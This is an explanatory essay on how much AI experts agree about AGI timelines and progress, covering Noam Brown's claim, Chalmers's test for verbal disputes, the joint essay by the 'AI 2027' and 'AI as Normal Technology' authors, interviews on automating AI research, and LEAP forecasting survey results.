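# Agreement among AI experts about AI progress, and how definitions hide it

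## What does it mean to say that AI experts agree?

Expert opinion about progress in artificial intelligence (AI) covers what current systems can do, how fast they will improve, and how they will affect work and society. Much of it concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities, and superintelligence, AI that far exceeds those abilities. Neither term has an agreed definition. Researchers, company heads, economists and professional forecasters publish views on when such systems might arrive, and governments and investors act on those views.

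News coverage often sorts people with these views into two camps. In March 2025, Fortune (2025) contrasted the heads of AI companies with academics. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had written that systems pointing towards AGI were "coming into view", and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had said that the milestone could come as early as 2026. Fortune reported that many researchers saw such claims as marketing.

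Noam Brown thinks that this picture is mostly wrong. Brown works at OpenAI on reasoning, the ability of a model to work through a problem at length before it answers. Latent Space, in *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, introduced Brown as one of the leading researchers in that area, with a share of the credit for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. In a post on the social network X in late 2025, Brown described two caricatures. One is the sceptic who thinks that large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, are a dead end and that the rest is hype. The other is the enthusiast who thinks that nothing is missing and that superintelligence is about to arrive. Leading researchers, Brown argued, mostly hold neither view. Most of them expect that:

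- current methods will have large effects on the economy and society;
- AGI will take further research breakthroughs;
- AGI will arrive within about 20 years all the same.

Brown's post makes two claims that need different evidence. The first is that experts' views overlap, and checking it requires asking the experts or reading their work carefully. The second is that public debate makes those experts look further apart than they are, and checking it requires comparing what they believe with what the public hears. Either claim could be true without the other. Experts might agree closely and get accurate coverage, or they might disagree a good deal and get coverage that exaggerates their disagreement.

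Individual experts who fit Brown's description are easy to find. The newsletter Understanding AI described a "palpable frustration with both extremes in the AI debate" in an interview with the researcher Andrej Karpathy. Karpathy thought the need to raise money had pushed AI leaders into unrealistic promises, but he was still "overall very bullish on technology". Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that Safe Superintelligence, which he co-founded, was "squarely an age of research company". The Decoder (2025) reported the interview as a turn away from ever-larger models. Two days later it added Sutskever's clarification that current methods would keep delivering improvements but that "something important" would still be missing. This is very close to Brown's middle position. However, a few prominent examples don't show how many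 other experts fit neither camp.

### Who counts as an expert

Brown's claim is about "leading researchers", and a lot depends on who gets onto that list.

Staff at the large AI laboratories see models before the public does and know what their employers will train next. Their money and reputations also depend on the outcome, and many of them took the job because they already expected the technology to work. Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, told Fortune that companies have "made these big investments, and they have to pay off". Kersting says even the companies' warnings serve their interests, because a company that calls its product too dangerous for anyone else to operate makes everyone else dependent on it.

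Academics have less of that incentive. They also have less access, and many AI professors work on problems that have little to do with large language models. But affiliation predicts opinion less well than the two-camp story suggests. Fortune's article counted Yann LeCun among the sceptics while he was chief AI scientist at Meta, which was spending heavily on AI. It also named Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most decorated academics in the field, among those who warn about the dangers of powerful AI.

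Economists know things that neither group does about how slowly firms adopt new tools and how adoption affects wages. An economist can accept an engineer's forecast of what machines will be able to do and still expect the effects to take decades. Professional forecasters usually have no special knowledge of machine learning, but their past predictions have come true more often than other people's. Surveys have at times found wide gaps between these groups, so "experts agree" may be true of one group but not of all four together.

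A claim that experts agree can also be circular. Someone who counts only people who take AGI seriously as leading researchers will find that leading researchers take AGI seriously. Similarly, anyone who dismisses believers in AGI as having fallen for the marketing will find that no credible expert believes in it.

### Propositions, dates and policies

Suppose that the list of experts is settled. They can still agree in several senses.

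AI experts can agree in the sense that they accept the same proposition, such as Brown's statement. This is the easiest kind of agreement to get, because almost anyone will accept a loose enough proposition. Twenty years from Brown's post is about 2045, so a researcher who expects AGI in 2028 and another who expects it in 2044 both accept "within about 20 years", though their forecasts are 16 years apart. Similarly, "probably" covers both a person who is 55% sure and a person who is 95% sure.

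Experts can also agree by giving similar dates. This is a stricter test, but similar dates can rest on incompatible beliefs. Suppose two researchers both say 2033. One expects today's language models to get there with more computing power and steady refinement. The other thinks those models will stall and is counting on a different method that does not exist yet. They disagree about almost everything that leads up to 2033, so their forecasts will diverge after the next disappointing model release.

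A forecast given as a single year also doesn't show how unsure the forecaster is. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (2025), the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini reported having "very wide error bars". Carlini would not have been surprised if language models outdid human experts at most economically useful cognitive tasks within three to five years, or if five years brought only better and cheaper versions of familiar models. A reporter could make Carlini seem to expect either outcome by quoting only half of this view. If many researchers are this uncertain, their forecasts overlap enormously, mainly because none of them claims to know much.

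Finally, experts can favour the same policy. In 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reported in a newsletter that about 1,337 employees had signed a statement asking the US government to help pace AI progress. Senior people from all the major Western laboratories signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Signatories did not have to name a date for AGI, so someone who expects it in two years could sign alongside someone who only wants a way to slow progress in case that forecast is right.

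People who share a concern can also disagree bitterly about what to do about it. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling on laboratories to pause the training of the most advanced systems for at least six months. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas write that some of the most deeply felt criticism came from researchers who were working to reduce the harms of AI. These critics objected that the letter focused on speculative risks and neglected harms the industry was already causing. Commentators came to speak of "AI ethics" against "AI safety", an earlier division into two camps that, as Bristow and colleagues point out, overlap.

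### Overlap and narrowing

People who make Brown's case often speak of "convergence", which can mean either overlap or narrowing. Overlap is how close experts' views are at one time, while narrowing means their views move closer together over time. One survey can measure overlap, but measuring narrowing requires at least two surveys that ask the same question, ideally of the same people.

People can easily mistake a shift in forecasts for a narrowing of their range. Suppose three researchers expect AGI in 2030, 2035 and 2045, and a year later they say 2028, 2033 and 2043. Journalists would correctly report that experts now expect AGI sooner, but the earliest and latest forecasts are 15 years apart in both rounds. If the researchers had instead moved to 2033, 2035 and 2038, the range would have shrunk to five years while the middle forecast stayed the same.

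AGI forecasts seem to have shifted more or less together in 2025, and then reversed. Wiblin (2026) recalls that expectations of AGI within a few years spread through the AI world early that year, after OpenAI's first reasoning models. In the second half of the year forecasts lengthened again, and ended up longer than they had been before those models appeared. People in the field may simply have been reacting to the same news, so we can learn little from the shift about whether their views moved closer together.

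There is evidence that forecasts from one small, much-quoted group, the chief executives of leading AI companies, have diverged. *Do You Feel the AGI Yet?*, an article from early 2026, reports that less than two years earlier these executives had fairly similar forecasts, with AGI arriving by the late 2020s. By 2026, some predicted powerful systems before the end of the year, others expected to wait a decade or more, and Altman said that AGI "kind of went whooshing by." These answers do not refute Brown, since they all fall within 20 years, but they count against any claim that the executives' views have been converging.

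Altman's remark raises a further difficulty. If one person says that AGI has already gone by and another says it is ten years off, they might disagree about what machines can do, or they might agree about that but mean different things by "AGI".

### Disputes about words

Philosophers call a disagreement a verbal dispute when it arises only because people use a word differently. The stock example comes from William James. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the trunk is always between them. Does the man go round the squirrel? He does if "going round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then beside it, then behind it. Everyone agrees on where the man and the squirrel were at each moment, so once they separate the two meanings they have nothing left to argue about.

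*Verbal Disputes*, a 2011 paper by David Chalmers, gives a more careful account. A dispute over a sentence is verbal when the parties disagree about the sentence only because they disagree about what some expression in it means. Whether a dispute is verbal depends on the people as well as the sentence. Two biologists and two children might argue over the same words, and only one of the arguments might be verbal.

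People are often bad at saying what they mean by a word, so Chalmers offers a test that does not require them to define it:

1. Ban the contested word.
2. Look for a sentence, in the words that remain, over which the parties still disagree and which was part of what they were arguing about.
3. If there is such a sentence, the dispute had some substance. If there is none, it was wholly verbal, with rare exceptions.

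Two neighbours are arguing about whether the new tram line is finished. Anna says it is, because trams have carried passengers since May. Ben says it isn't, because two of the stops are still behind fences. If they describe the line without using the word "finished", both say that the trams run and that two stops are shut, so they disagree only about what the word means. They would disagree about the line itself if both used "finished" to mean that every stop is open, but Anna believed that all of them were open and Ben believed that two were not. They would then still disagree after dropping the word, and could find out who was right by walking along the line.

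The leftover disagreement must be *part of* the original one. Anna and Ben may also disagree about the fares, but that disagreement doesn't count, because no answer about fares would settle whether the line is finished. Chalmers's rough rule is that a leftover disagreement is part of the original if agreeing on the leftover sentence, whether as true or as false, would lead reasonable people in the parties' position to agree on the original too. He contrasts an argument over whether O. J. Simpson was a murderer with one over whether Pluto is a planet. People who stop using the word "murderer" can still disagree about whether Simpson used a knife on his ex-wife, but it is hard to find anything about Pluto itself that the parties to the other argument would dispute once they stopped using "planet".

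If the remaining sentence contains another ambiguous word, the parties can ban that word too. For arguments of the form "What is X?", Chalmers suggests labeling the two sides' definitions X₁ and X₂ and asking whether the parties disagree about either. For AGI, this means asking each expert for a date under each definition instead of a single date for "AGI".

The test has limits. In a language with only one moral word, say "good", banning it would leave people unable to state a real moral disagreement. Chalmers thinks such cases are rare in a language as rich as English. Some verbal disputes also matter a great deal, as when a contract or a law depends on what a word covers. Calling a dispute merely verbal is also a strong claim because, as Cohnitz (2020) observes in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, the right thing to do with such a dispute is to declare it over. If the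 parties disagree about the facts as well as the word, this will end the argument with the factual disagreement unresolved.

Brown's use of "AGI" shows how much one person's meaning for the word can change. In The Transcript Desk's *A Single Number Doesn’t Make Sense Anymore*, an interview from 2026, Brown recalled predicting in late 2017, with more than 90% confidence, that no AI would write a thought-provoking novel within ten years. An AI that could do so would have made the Brown of 2017 "very afraid of AGI". By 2026 Brown thought that existing models could probably produce such a novel with enough scaffolding (extra software that organises a model's work on a long task). Brown guessed that this would probably not be sufficient for AGI, though the Brown of 2017 would have said it was. Brown's earlier and later views could therefore agree on every fact about the novel and still differ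 on whether AGI had arrived.

Chalmers notes that agreement can also be merely verbal, when people assent to the same sentence only because they read it differently. "AGI within 20 years" is a likely example. If one researcher means software that can do most office work and another means a machine that can do anything a person can, they can both accept the sentence while predicting different things. So definitions can make experts look closer together than they are, as well as further apart, and someone who applies Chalmers's test only to disagreements will overestimate how much experts agree.

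The rest of Brown's statement needs the same check. "Further breakthroughs" might mean a few improvements to the way laboratories now train large neural networks, or it might mean replacing those networks with something else. If the people who had agreed were asked which of the two is needed, some of them would disagree. "Large effects" is also ambiguous. An economist might use the phrase for an extra half a percentage point of growth a year, and an engineer at a laboratory might use it for the end of most office jobs.

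## What do experts with opposing reputations agree on when they write it down?

People who think they disagree about AI can test this by trying to write a text they would all sign, as two groups with opposite reputations did in November 2025. One group had published a scenario in which AI overtakes people at every task during 2027. The other had argued that AI will change the world about as gradually as electricity did. Their joint essay lists eleven points of agreement, five about progress and six about policy, so it bears directly on Brown's claim that experts' views overlap.

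### The two positions

Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) predict in *AI 2027* that superhuman AI will have a greater impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution had. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of a forecasting programme run by RAND, a research institute. Their scenario follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, which focuses on building AI that can speed up AI research. By early 2026, AI assistants speed up its research on better training methods by 50%, and in January 2027 a newer model brings that research to three times the unassisted pace. During that year, AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at all tasks.

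The title of *AI 2027* gave some readers the wrong idea of its forecast. The forecasters thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AGI, but they gave more than half of the probability to later years, so their median estimates were after 2027. They added a note explaining this in November 2025.

The Knight First Amendment Institute happened to publish *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two weeks after the scenario. Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the word allows for enormous effects, but they expect those effects to take decades. Researchers have to invent a method, then companies have to turn it into useful products, and then people and organisations have to change how they work. Each stage limits how fast the effects can arrive. Electric power took nearly 40 years to show up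 in productivity statistics, because factory owners gained little from it until they had redesigned their factories around production lines.

Narayanan and Kapoor also distrust benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI systems. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% of people taking the bar exam, but the exam mostly tests memorised knowledge, which is a strength of language models, so the score is weak evidence of whether GPT-4 could practise law. They think the usual idea of superintelligence is incoherent. They expect people to stay in control of AI and to spend a growing share of their work supervising it.

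Neither side thought the truth lay somewhere in between. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, described the two positions as coherent worldviews with different accounts of cause and effect, so anyone who mixed them might contradict themselves. They thought that if their own view was wrong, it would probably be "wrong wholesale". They also objected to their reputation as sceptics, which they thought made sense only inside "the Silicon Valley bubble". The AI Futures Project's reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, called the main disagreement "paradigmatic". The project expected AI to start improving itself within two to ten years, and the resulting models to make the limits Narayanan and Kapoor described irrelevant.

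### The workshop and the essay

Nicholas Carlini brought the two sides together. In July 2025 he, Kapoor and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, attended a closed workshop on automating AI research. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, hosted it. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) recall two days of looking for strongly held near-term disagreements. They were "all quite surprised when the effort failed."

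Carlini wrote a first draft from conversations at the workshop and elsewhere. Kapoor, Narayanan, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen then rewrote it several times, until they were satisfied that it represented their views. Asterisk magazine published the result on 12 November 2025.

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report by the workshop's organisers, puts more weight on disagreement. It says that participants with strong views fell into two clusters. One expected rapid progress towards highly automated research and very advanced AI, and the other expected slower progress that levels off much earlier. Participants reached no consensus about which was more likely. Larsen co-wrote this report too, and it thanks Kapoor and Carlini for their part in the discussion, so a difference in who took part doesn't fully explain why the two accounts differ. The joint essay is about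 the next few years, while the two clusters differed mainly about where AI progress will end up.

However, Toner and colleagues also found that each cluster could explain away evidence against its view, which makes the near-term agreement less impressive. For example, AI systems in 2025 struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. Someone expecting slow progress could treat this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone expecting fast progress could blame poor software tools that developers would soon improve. If both views fit almost anything that might happen in the next two or three years, the people who hold them will have little to disagree about over that period, even if they disagree widely about 2040.

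### What the authors agreed about progress

Kapoor and colleagues thought that different meanings of "strong AGI" had caused "substantial confusion", so they chose a single definition. They summarize it as "humans in the cloud", meaning AI systems that are at least as good as the best people at learning, adapting, handling unfamiliar situations, working on their own and coordinating with one another. Such systems can do virtually everything humans can, just as well, but faster and more cheaply.

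This definition is demanding enough to exclude a system that could do most office work but learned new jobs more slowly than a talented person.

The five agreements about progress use this definition, and each side attached its own qualifications:

| Both sides accept | Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen add | Kapoor and Narayanan add |
|---|---|---|
| AI is a normal technology before strong AGI. | It might stop being normal somewhat earlier, as AI gets close to strong AGI. | Nothing: this is their original position. |
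| Strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it came within the next decade. | It will more likely than not come within the next decade. | In that case their view would have failed or stopped being useful. |
| AI will probably soon match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks. | Some benchmarks are important evidence of how close automated AI research is. | High scores do not mean that a job is easy to automate. People will outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. |
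| AI may still fail at everyday tasks in 2029, and strong AGI will probably not arrive before then. | They agree about the date "only barely". | They do not expect strong AGI any time soon. |
| AI will be at least as big a deal as the internet. | Far more important AI will follow very rapidly. | Slow adoption will hold back its effects, as it did with earlier technologies. |

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, also gave the years by which they each saw a 50% chance of strong AGI. Kokotajlo said 2030, Lifland 2035 and Larsen 2033. In April, Kokotajlo had said 2028 and the other two 2031.

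### How much the agreements tell us

The second agreement follows almost directly from the definition of strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to stay normal partly because workers whose tasks it takes over will move to tasks it can't do. Strong AGI, as the authors define it, could do those tasks too, so Narayanan and Kapoor could agree that it would not be normal without changing their view. They did accept that strong AGI would count against them if it arrived within the decade, but they think their framework might still be useful if it arrived by a slower route.

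The experts who share this definition also disagree about what could meet it. Kapoor and Narayanan consider AGI of any kind a joint property of a system and its environment. They think no laboratory will produce strong AGI just by training larger language models, because a system would have to learn from long use in the real world. The other three see current models as early signs of strong AGI.

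The first agreement isn't true by definition, because an AI that could do nine-tenths of all jobs would fall short of strong AGI and could still upend the economy. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen are therefore making a real prediction when they say they expect the period before strong AGI to be fairly normal. Kapoor and colleagues explain that when AI automates one part of AI research, the remaining parts become the bottleneck, so progress speeds up, "but not dramatically so".

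This seems to conflict with the scenario from April. The model that triples OpenBrain's pace in January 2027 is not strong AGI, because it chooses research directions only about as well as a scientist in the bottom quarter of the company's staff. Either the scenario's writers had changed their minds or they do not consider a tripling dramatic. An operational definition of "dramatically", such as a doubling of the normal pace, would have shown whether the two sides agreed.

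The agreement about benchmarks is weaker in the details than in the heading, which is that most benchmarks "will likely saturate soon". Under it, the authors claim only that it is "possible" for AI to beat the best humans by 2027 or 2028 on all of the tests in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. People who put the chance anywhere from 10% to 90% could agree with that claim.

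The same problem affects the claim about everyday tasks. The authors write that none of them would be "that surprised" if AI could not reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website by the end of 2029. Suppose one author gives this failure a 25% chance and another gives it 80%. Neither would be greatly surprised by a failure, so both can agree to the sentence, even though they would take opposite sides of an even bet. The authors make a firmer claim when they write that AI will "probably" still fail regularly at some tasks that people find simple, but they don't attach a test to it.

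Statements about what is possible can still correct a reputation. Readers who thought the *AI 2027* authors were certain of superhuman AI by 2029 learn from the essay that they could imagine AI still bungling a travel booking that year. The essay also shows that Narayanan and Kapoor could imagine a single system outscoring the best experts on every listed test, which corrects the impression that they expected AI to stall. This was a small concession, since they had already argued that high scores show little about usefulness. The essay is therefore decent evidence against the caricatures, but much weaker evidence that the two groups' forecasts are close.

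The most precise agreement is that strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029, a claim with a date, a definition and a rough probability. But much depends on the date chosen. All five authors happened to be on the same side of 2029, but they would have split three against two on whether strong AGI would arrive by the end of 2035. The timing of the essay also helped. Kokotajlo could not have accepted the sentence in April, when his median was 2028. By November 2026 it would again have been harder to accept, because *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027.

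A riskier prediction is that the world in early 2029 will look basically as it did in 2025, with people still doing most jobs and AI unable to discover new science independently. Events could prove either part wrong, and many people who expect fast progress would have refused to sign it.

"At least as big a deal as the internet" sets only a lower limit, and Narayanan and Kapoor had compared AI to the internet from the start. They added that they expect AI could eventually automate most cognitive tasks, much as machines took over most physical work after the Industrial Revolution. This is more surprising, given their reputation as sceptics. They still think people will have plenty to do, such as controlling AI systems and deciding how to use them.

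The six policy agreements are easier to summarise. All five authors think that:

- nobody has solved alignment, the problem of training AI to act in line with human values and expectations;
- current AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems, such as nuclear weapons;
- developers should disclose their safety measures and let independent auditors evaluate their systems;
- governments need enough technical expertise to follow what the industry is doing;
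- the spread of useful AI through the economy is generally good;
- very rapid AI progress in secret would be dangerous.

They presented these as sensible measures whichever side turns out to be right, so their agreement on them is little evidence of how close the two forecasts are. The harder policy questions remain open. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen consider alignment extremely important for strong AGI because they expect other ways of controlling it to fail. Narayanan and Kapoor had warned in April that drastic measures aimed at superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

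### What 25 researchers said separately

Agreement among researchers interviewed separately is harder to attribute to careful drafting than agreement among co-authors, who can revise a sentence until nobody objects to it. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025 and kept them anonymous. They included people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Berkeley, Princeton and Stanford.

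The interviewers invited 182 people, and 25 took part. They found seven of the participants by searching for papers on subjects such as "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion", and eight through conference workshops on related subjects. They found the other ten through professional contacts and recommendations, including recommendations of people who might disagree. Seven participants worked at companies building the most advanced models, and four had left such companies. Nine were academics, including five PhD students, and the remaining five came from other companies and nonprofits.

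Most people in the sample had already thought about self-improving AI, and all were willing to spend an hour on it. The sample can't show how common any view is among AI researchers in general, and Field and colleagues do not claim a consensus.

The interviewers tried to prevent verbal disputes by defining terms as they came up. They defined an intelligence explosion as AI building better AI, which builds better AI still, faster each time, until the process no longer needs people. They counted a system as automating AI research if it could "meaningfully contribute" to developing the most advanced models. This was looser than an earlier definition by Daniel Eth, which required AI that could substitute for any remote research worker at a leading company.

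Field and colleagues chose the looser version to avoid steering people towards a particular scenario, but it also makes agreement easier. A good coding assistant arguably meets it already, so two participants could both expect such systems while one pictures a handy tool and the other pictures a replacement for the whole research staff.

Seventeen participants described roughly the same path:

1. AI tools speed up researchers' work, especially programming, while people oversee everything.
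2. AI handles parts of a research project alone, while people choose the direction.
3. AI carries out complete cycles of research without people.

One company researcher thought a model that was really good at coding would be "almost already very good at ML R&D" (machine-learning research and development). Fifteen participants, including both optimists and sceptics, distinguished between carrying out research and having good ideas for it, and often expected having good ideas to be harder for AI.

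Nobody negotiated these answers, but the questions may have encouraged them. Early on, the interviewers asked how participants expected AI to accelerate AI research, which assumes that it will. They also asked whether participants had read *AI 2027*, and described the scenario to those who hadn't. In the scenario, the company OpenBrain follows much the same path that the 17 described.

Twenty of the 25 participants named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, given in 18 interviews, was that it would make every other risk worse. One participant said, "It just speeds up other threat models." In 17 interviews, people also worried that AI would develop faster than anyone could understand or control it. The group was recruited largely for its interest in the subject, so a high count is to be expected.

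The exact counts also need some caution. Severin Field devised the answer categories alone, and the team used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to classify participants' positions on several questions. In the abstract, 17 of 25 participants expect companies or governments to increasingly keep the most capable research models to themselves, while the figure in the results is half of the 20 who gave a clear answer about what companies would do.

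Experts' predictions diverged about what would happen once AI could develop AI autonomously. In *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, Field (2026) reports that participants accepted that AI can improve AI development, but disagreed about whether the improvements would compound into a runaway process, and how soon. Sixteen expressed doubts about a runaway process at some point. Participants also disagreed about the path to autonomous AI development. Twelve of the 21 who gave a clear answer expected existing trends to continue until AI could match human AI researchers, while others expected major obstacles. Those who expected a runaway process disagreed about whether it would be good or bad.

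The disagreement in the joint essay starts at about the same point. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen expect automated AI research to cause an explosion in capabilities, while Kapoor and Narayanan expect bottlenecks outside the laboratory, such as a lack of real-world data, to prevent one. The sources also overlap on policy. Field's participants were divided over "red lines", fixed limits that would trigger a strong response from developers or governments, but most of them liked the idea of more transparency. So did most people at the CSET workshop, and the joint essay favours it too.

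Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement, while academics more often saw obstacles that would require new ideas. One PhD student doubted that current language models could come up with a groundbreaking idea, partly because nobody can tell in advance which ideas will be groundbreaking.

The two groups also differed in how freely they could talk about the subject. Everyone at the leading companies reported regular internal discussions of self-improving AI. Another PhD student said that a person who raised it in a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

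Participants suggested several reasons for this split. Some pointed out that believers leave universities for the companies, and sceptics added that companies have investors to impress. A former company researcher gave more weight to experience, saying that people inside the laboratories remember the objections others raised two and four years earlier and saw them proved false. The interviews can't separate these explanations.

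There were exceptions on both sides. One professor saw no obstacle to AI doing the work of a PhD student, and one company researcher expected gradual change that outsiders could observe. The sample included only seven current company researchers and nine academics, so a few different participants could have made the split look much wider or almost disappear.

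## How far apart are experts' forecasts in surveys?

Interviews with 25 researchers can show how people in the field reason, but measuring how much the field disagrees takes more people, identical questions and numerical answers. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has collected such answers since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes how the panel works and reports its first three waves of questions. Arvind Narayanan, who also co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, is a co-author of the paper.

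### Who answers, and how

The panel had 339 experts when the paper came out in November 2025: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. Sixty superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate forecasts on many subjects) and about 1,400 members of the US public answer the same questions.

Panelists get five or six questions a month, and the organisers plan to continue for at least three years. An expert who completes every survey earns $2,000 a year, and the organisers also award prizes for accurate forecasts and good written explanations. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, compared with 90 minutes for the median superforecaster.

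On many questions, each panelist gives three numbers, which together show how unsure that person is. For example, a panelist forecasting the share of US working hours in which people will use generative AI gives a median, a lower figure that they think the true share has a 25% chance of falling below, and a higher figure that they think it has a 25% chance of exceeding.

Each question comes with rules for settling the answer, which should prevent most disputes over what words mean. But such questions are hard to write. Murphy and colleagues dropped one about AI in schools because panelists had badly misunderstood it.

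The experts are also not a random sample. Murphy and colleagues drew up a list of about 4,000 people, about 7% of whom had completed a survey. Others joined the panel on the recommendation of invited experts. Among those who answered the first wave, 28% had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of the original list. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to direct resources to where they do the most good, and many of its members work on AI risk. Staff of the top AI laboratories were underrepresented, at 8% of respondents compared with 18% of the list.

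Murphy and colleagues corrected for this by giving more weight to the kinds of people who were underrepresented, and their main results barely changed. This is reassuring, but weighting can't recover opinions that nobody on the panel holds. If the laboratory employees who expect AGI soonest are too busy to answer surveys, giving more weight to colleagues who do answer won't add the missing views.

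### What the first waves found

The table shows how widely the experts' forecasts varied. Half of the experts gave answers between the values in the two outer columns, a quarter gave lower answers and a quarter gave higher ones.

| Forecast | Lower quartile | Median expert | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of US working hours in which people use generative AI, 2030 | 9% | 18% | 30% |
| Chance that AI solves a Millennium Prize Problem, or helps substantially, by 2030 | 10% | 20% | 50% |
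| The same by 2040 | 30% | 60% | 81% |
| Share of sales of newly approved US drugs that comes from drugs discovered with AI, 2040 | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| Growth in white-collar jobs, January 2025 to December 2030 | −4% | 2% | 5% |

The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous problems in mathematics. (AI agents at OpenAI solved one in September 2026, so panelists will not have to wait until 2040 to learn who was right.)

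The experts' forecasts differ widely. The upper-quartile forecast for drugs is five times the lower-quartile forecast, and experts disagree about whether the number of white-collar jobs will rise or fall.

Even experts with low forecasts expect AI use at work to grow. Generative AI assisted about 4% of US working hours in late 2024, so an expert who forecasts 9% for 2030 expects the share to more than double. That expert and one who forecasts 30% could both agree with Noam Brown's statement that current methods will have large effects, though the second expects more than three times as much AI-assisted work as the first.

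Experts also disagreed about how much agreement there was. One wrote of a "wide consensus on the rapid evolution of AI", while another called a scenario of rapid progress "unhinged". In that scenario, by 2030 AI outcompetes any human software engineer, writes Pulitzer-worthy novels and independently develops new cancer cures. On average, experts expected 23% of panelists to say in 2030 that this scenario came closest to reality, and 28% to choose a scenario of slow progress. An early version of the paper misreported these shares as probabilities.

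Experts' professions explain little of the disagreement. Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, and few were statistically significant. So economists disagree with one another about as much as they disagree with computer scientists. But with roughly 70 to 120 people in each group, the survey could easily miss a moderate difference. The survey is also a poor test of whether people at the leading laboratories think differently, because only 20 of the 76 industry experts worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

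The heads of those laboratories do seem to be outliers. In January 2025 Dario Amodei predicted that by 2026 or 2027 AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things". The median expert on the panel expected much slower progress, although Murphy and colleagues point out that statements like Amodei's are too loose to compare directly with survey answers.

Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts but expected slightly less progress. Todd (2026) found in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that both groups had expected progress to be slower than it was, so their agreement did not mean their forecasts were accurate.

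The public expected less progress than the experts did on 71% of the 68 forecasts that Murphy and colleagues compared, and more on 21%. But the two groups' answers overlap heavily. If a random expert were paired with a random member of the public, the expert would predict faster progress about 58% of the time, leaving ties aside.

### When the panel expects AGI

LEAP asked for a date in Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The results appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a post by the organisation that runs the panel. For this question, AGI meant a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

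- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional who is better than 90% of their peers, by the standards of 2025, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in the job.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. The median expert said 80%. Panelists then forecast when this would happen, assuming that it would. The experts' median forecasts were a 25% chance by 2039, a 50% chance by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80%, but their forecasts reached a 50% chance slightly earlier, in 2047.

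The institute summarised this as a median forecast that AGI "will occur by 2050", which is easy to misread. The dates leave out the 20% chance that the panel never recognises AGI this century. To get the overall chance for each year, the conditional chance has to be multiplied by 0.8:

| By the end of | Chance if AGI comes before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
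| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

So the overall chance by 2050 is only 40%. It reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, because 80% of 62.5% is 50%. Since 62.5% is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, the date is about 2057 if the conditional chance rises steadily between those years.

The median of the experts' overall dates could differ from 2057 by several years. The expert who gave the middle probability was probably not the one who gave the middle date, and experts who are more confident that AGI will come at all may also expect it sooner.

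The same arithmetic puts the panel's overall chance of AGI by 2045 at only about 30%, so the survey does not support Brown's claim that most leading researchers expect AGI within about 20 years. Brown might reply that LEAP includes many economists and policy specialists and too few people from AI laboratories, or that this definition is stricter than the one most researchers have in mind.

The wording of the question may also have made the predicted date later. Panelists predicted when most of the panel would accept that AGI exists, which could be years after an individual panelist accepts it.

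A footnote in the post defines AGI differently from the main text. Under the footnote's definition, AGI arrives when a commercial system beats the *top* human performance on "the vast majority of non-physical work tasks", regardless of cost. An AI accountant that was better than 95% of accountants but worse than the best ones could meet the main text's performance standard but not the footnote's. A system that beat the best people at everything but cost 20 times as much as they do would meet only the footnote's definition. The dates presumably apply to the main text's definition, since the institute sets out the question there, but a reader who quotes the footnote will attach them to a different definition.

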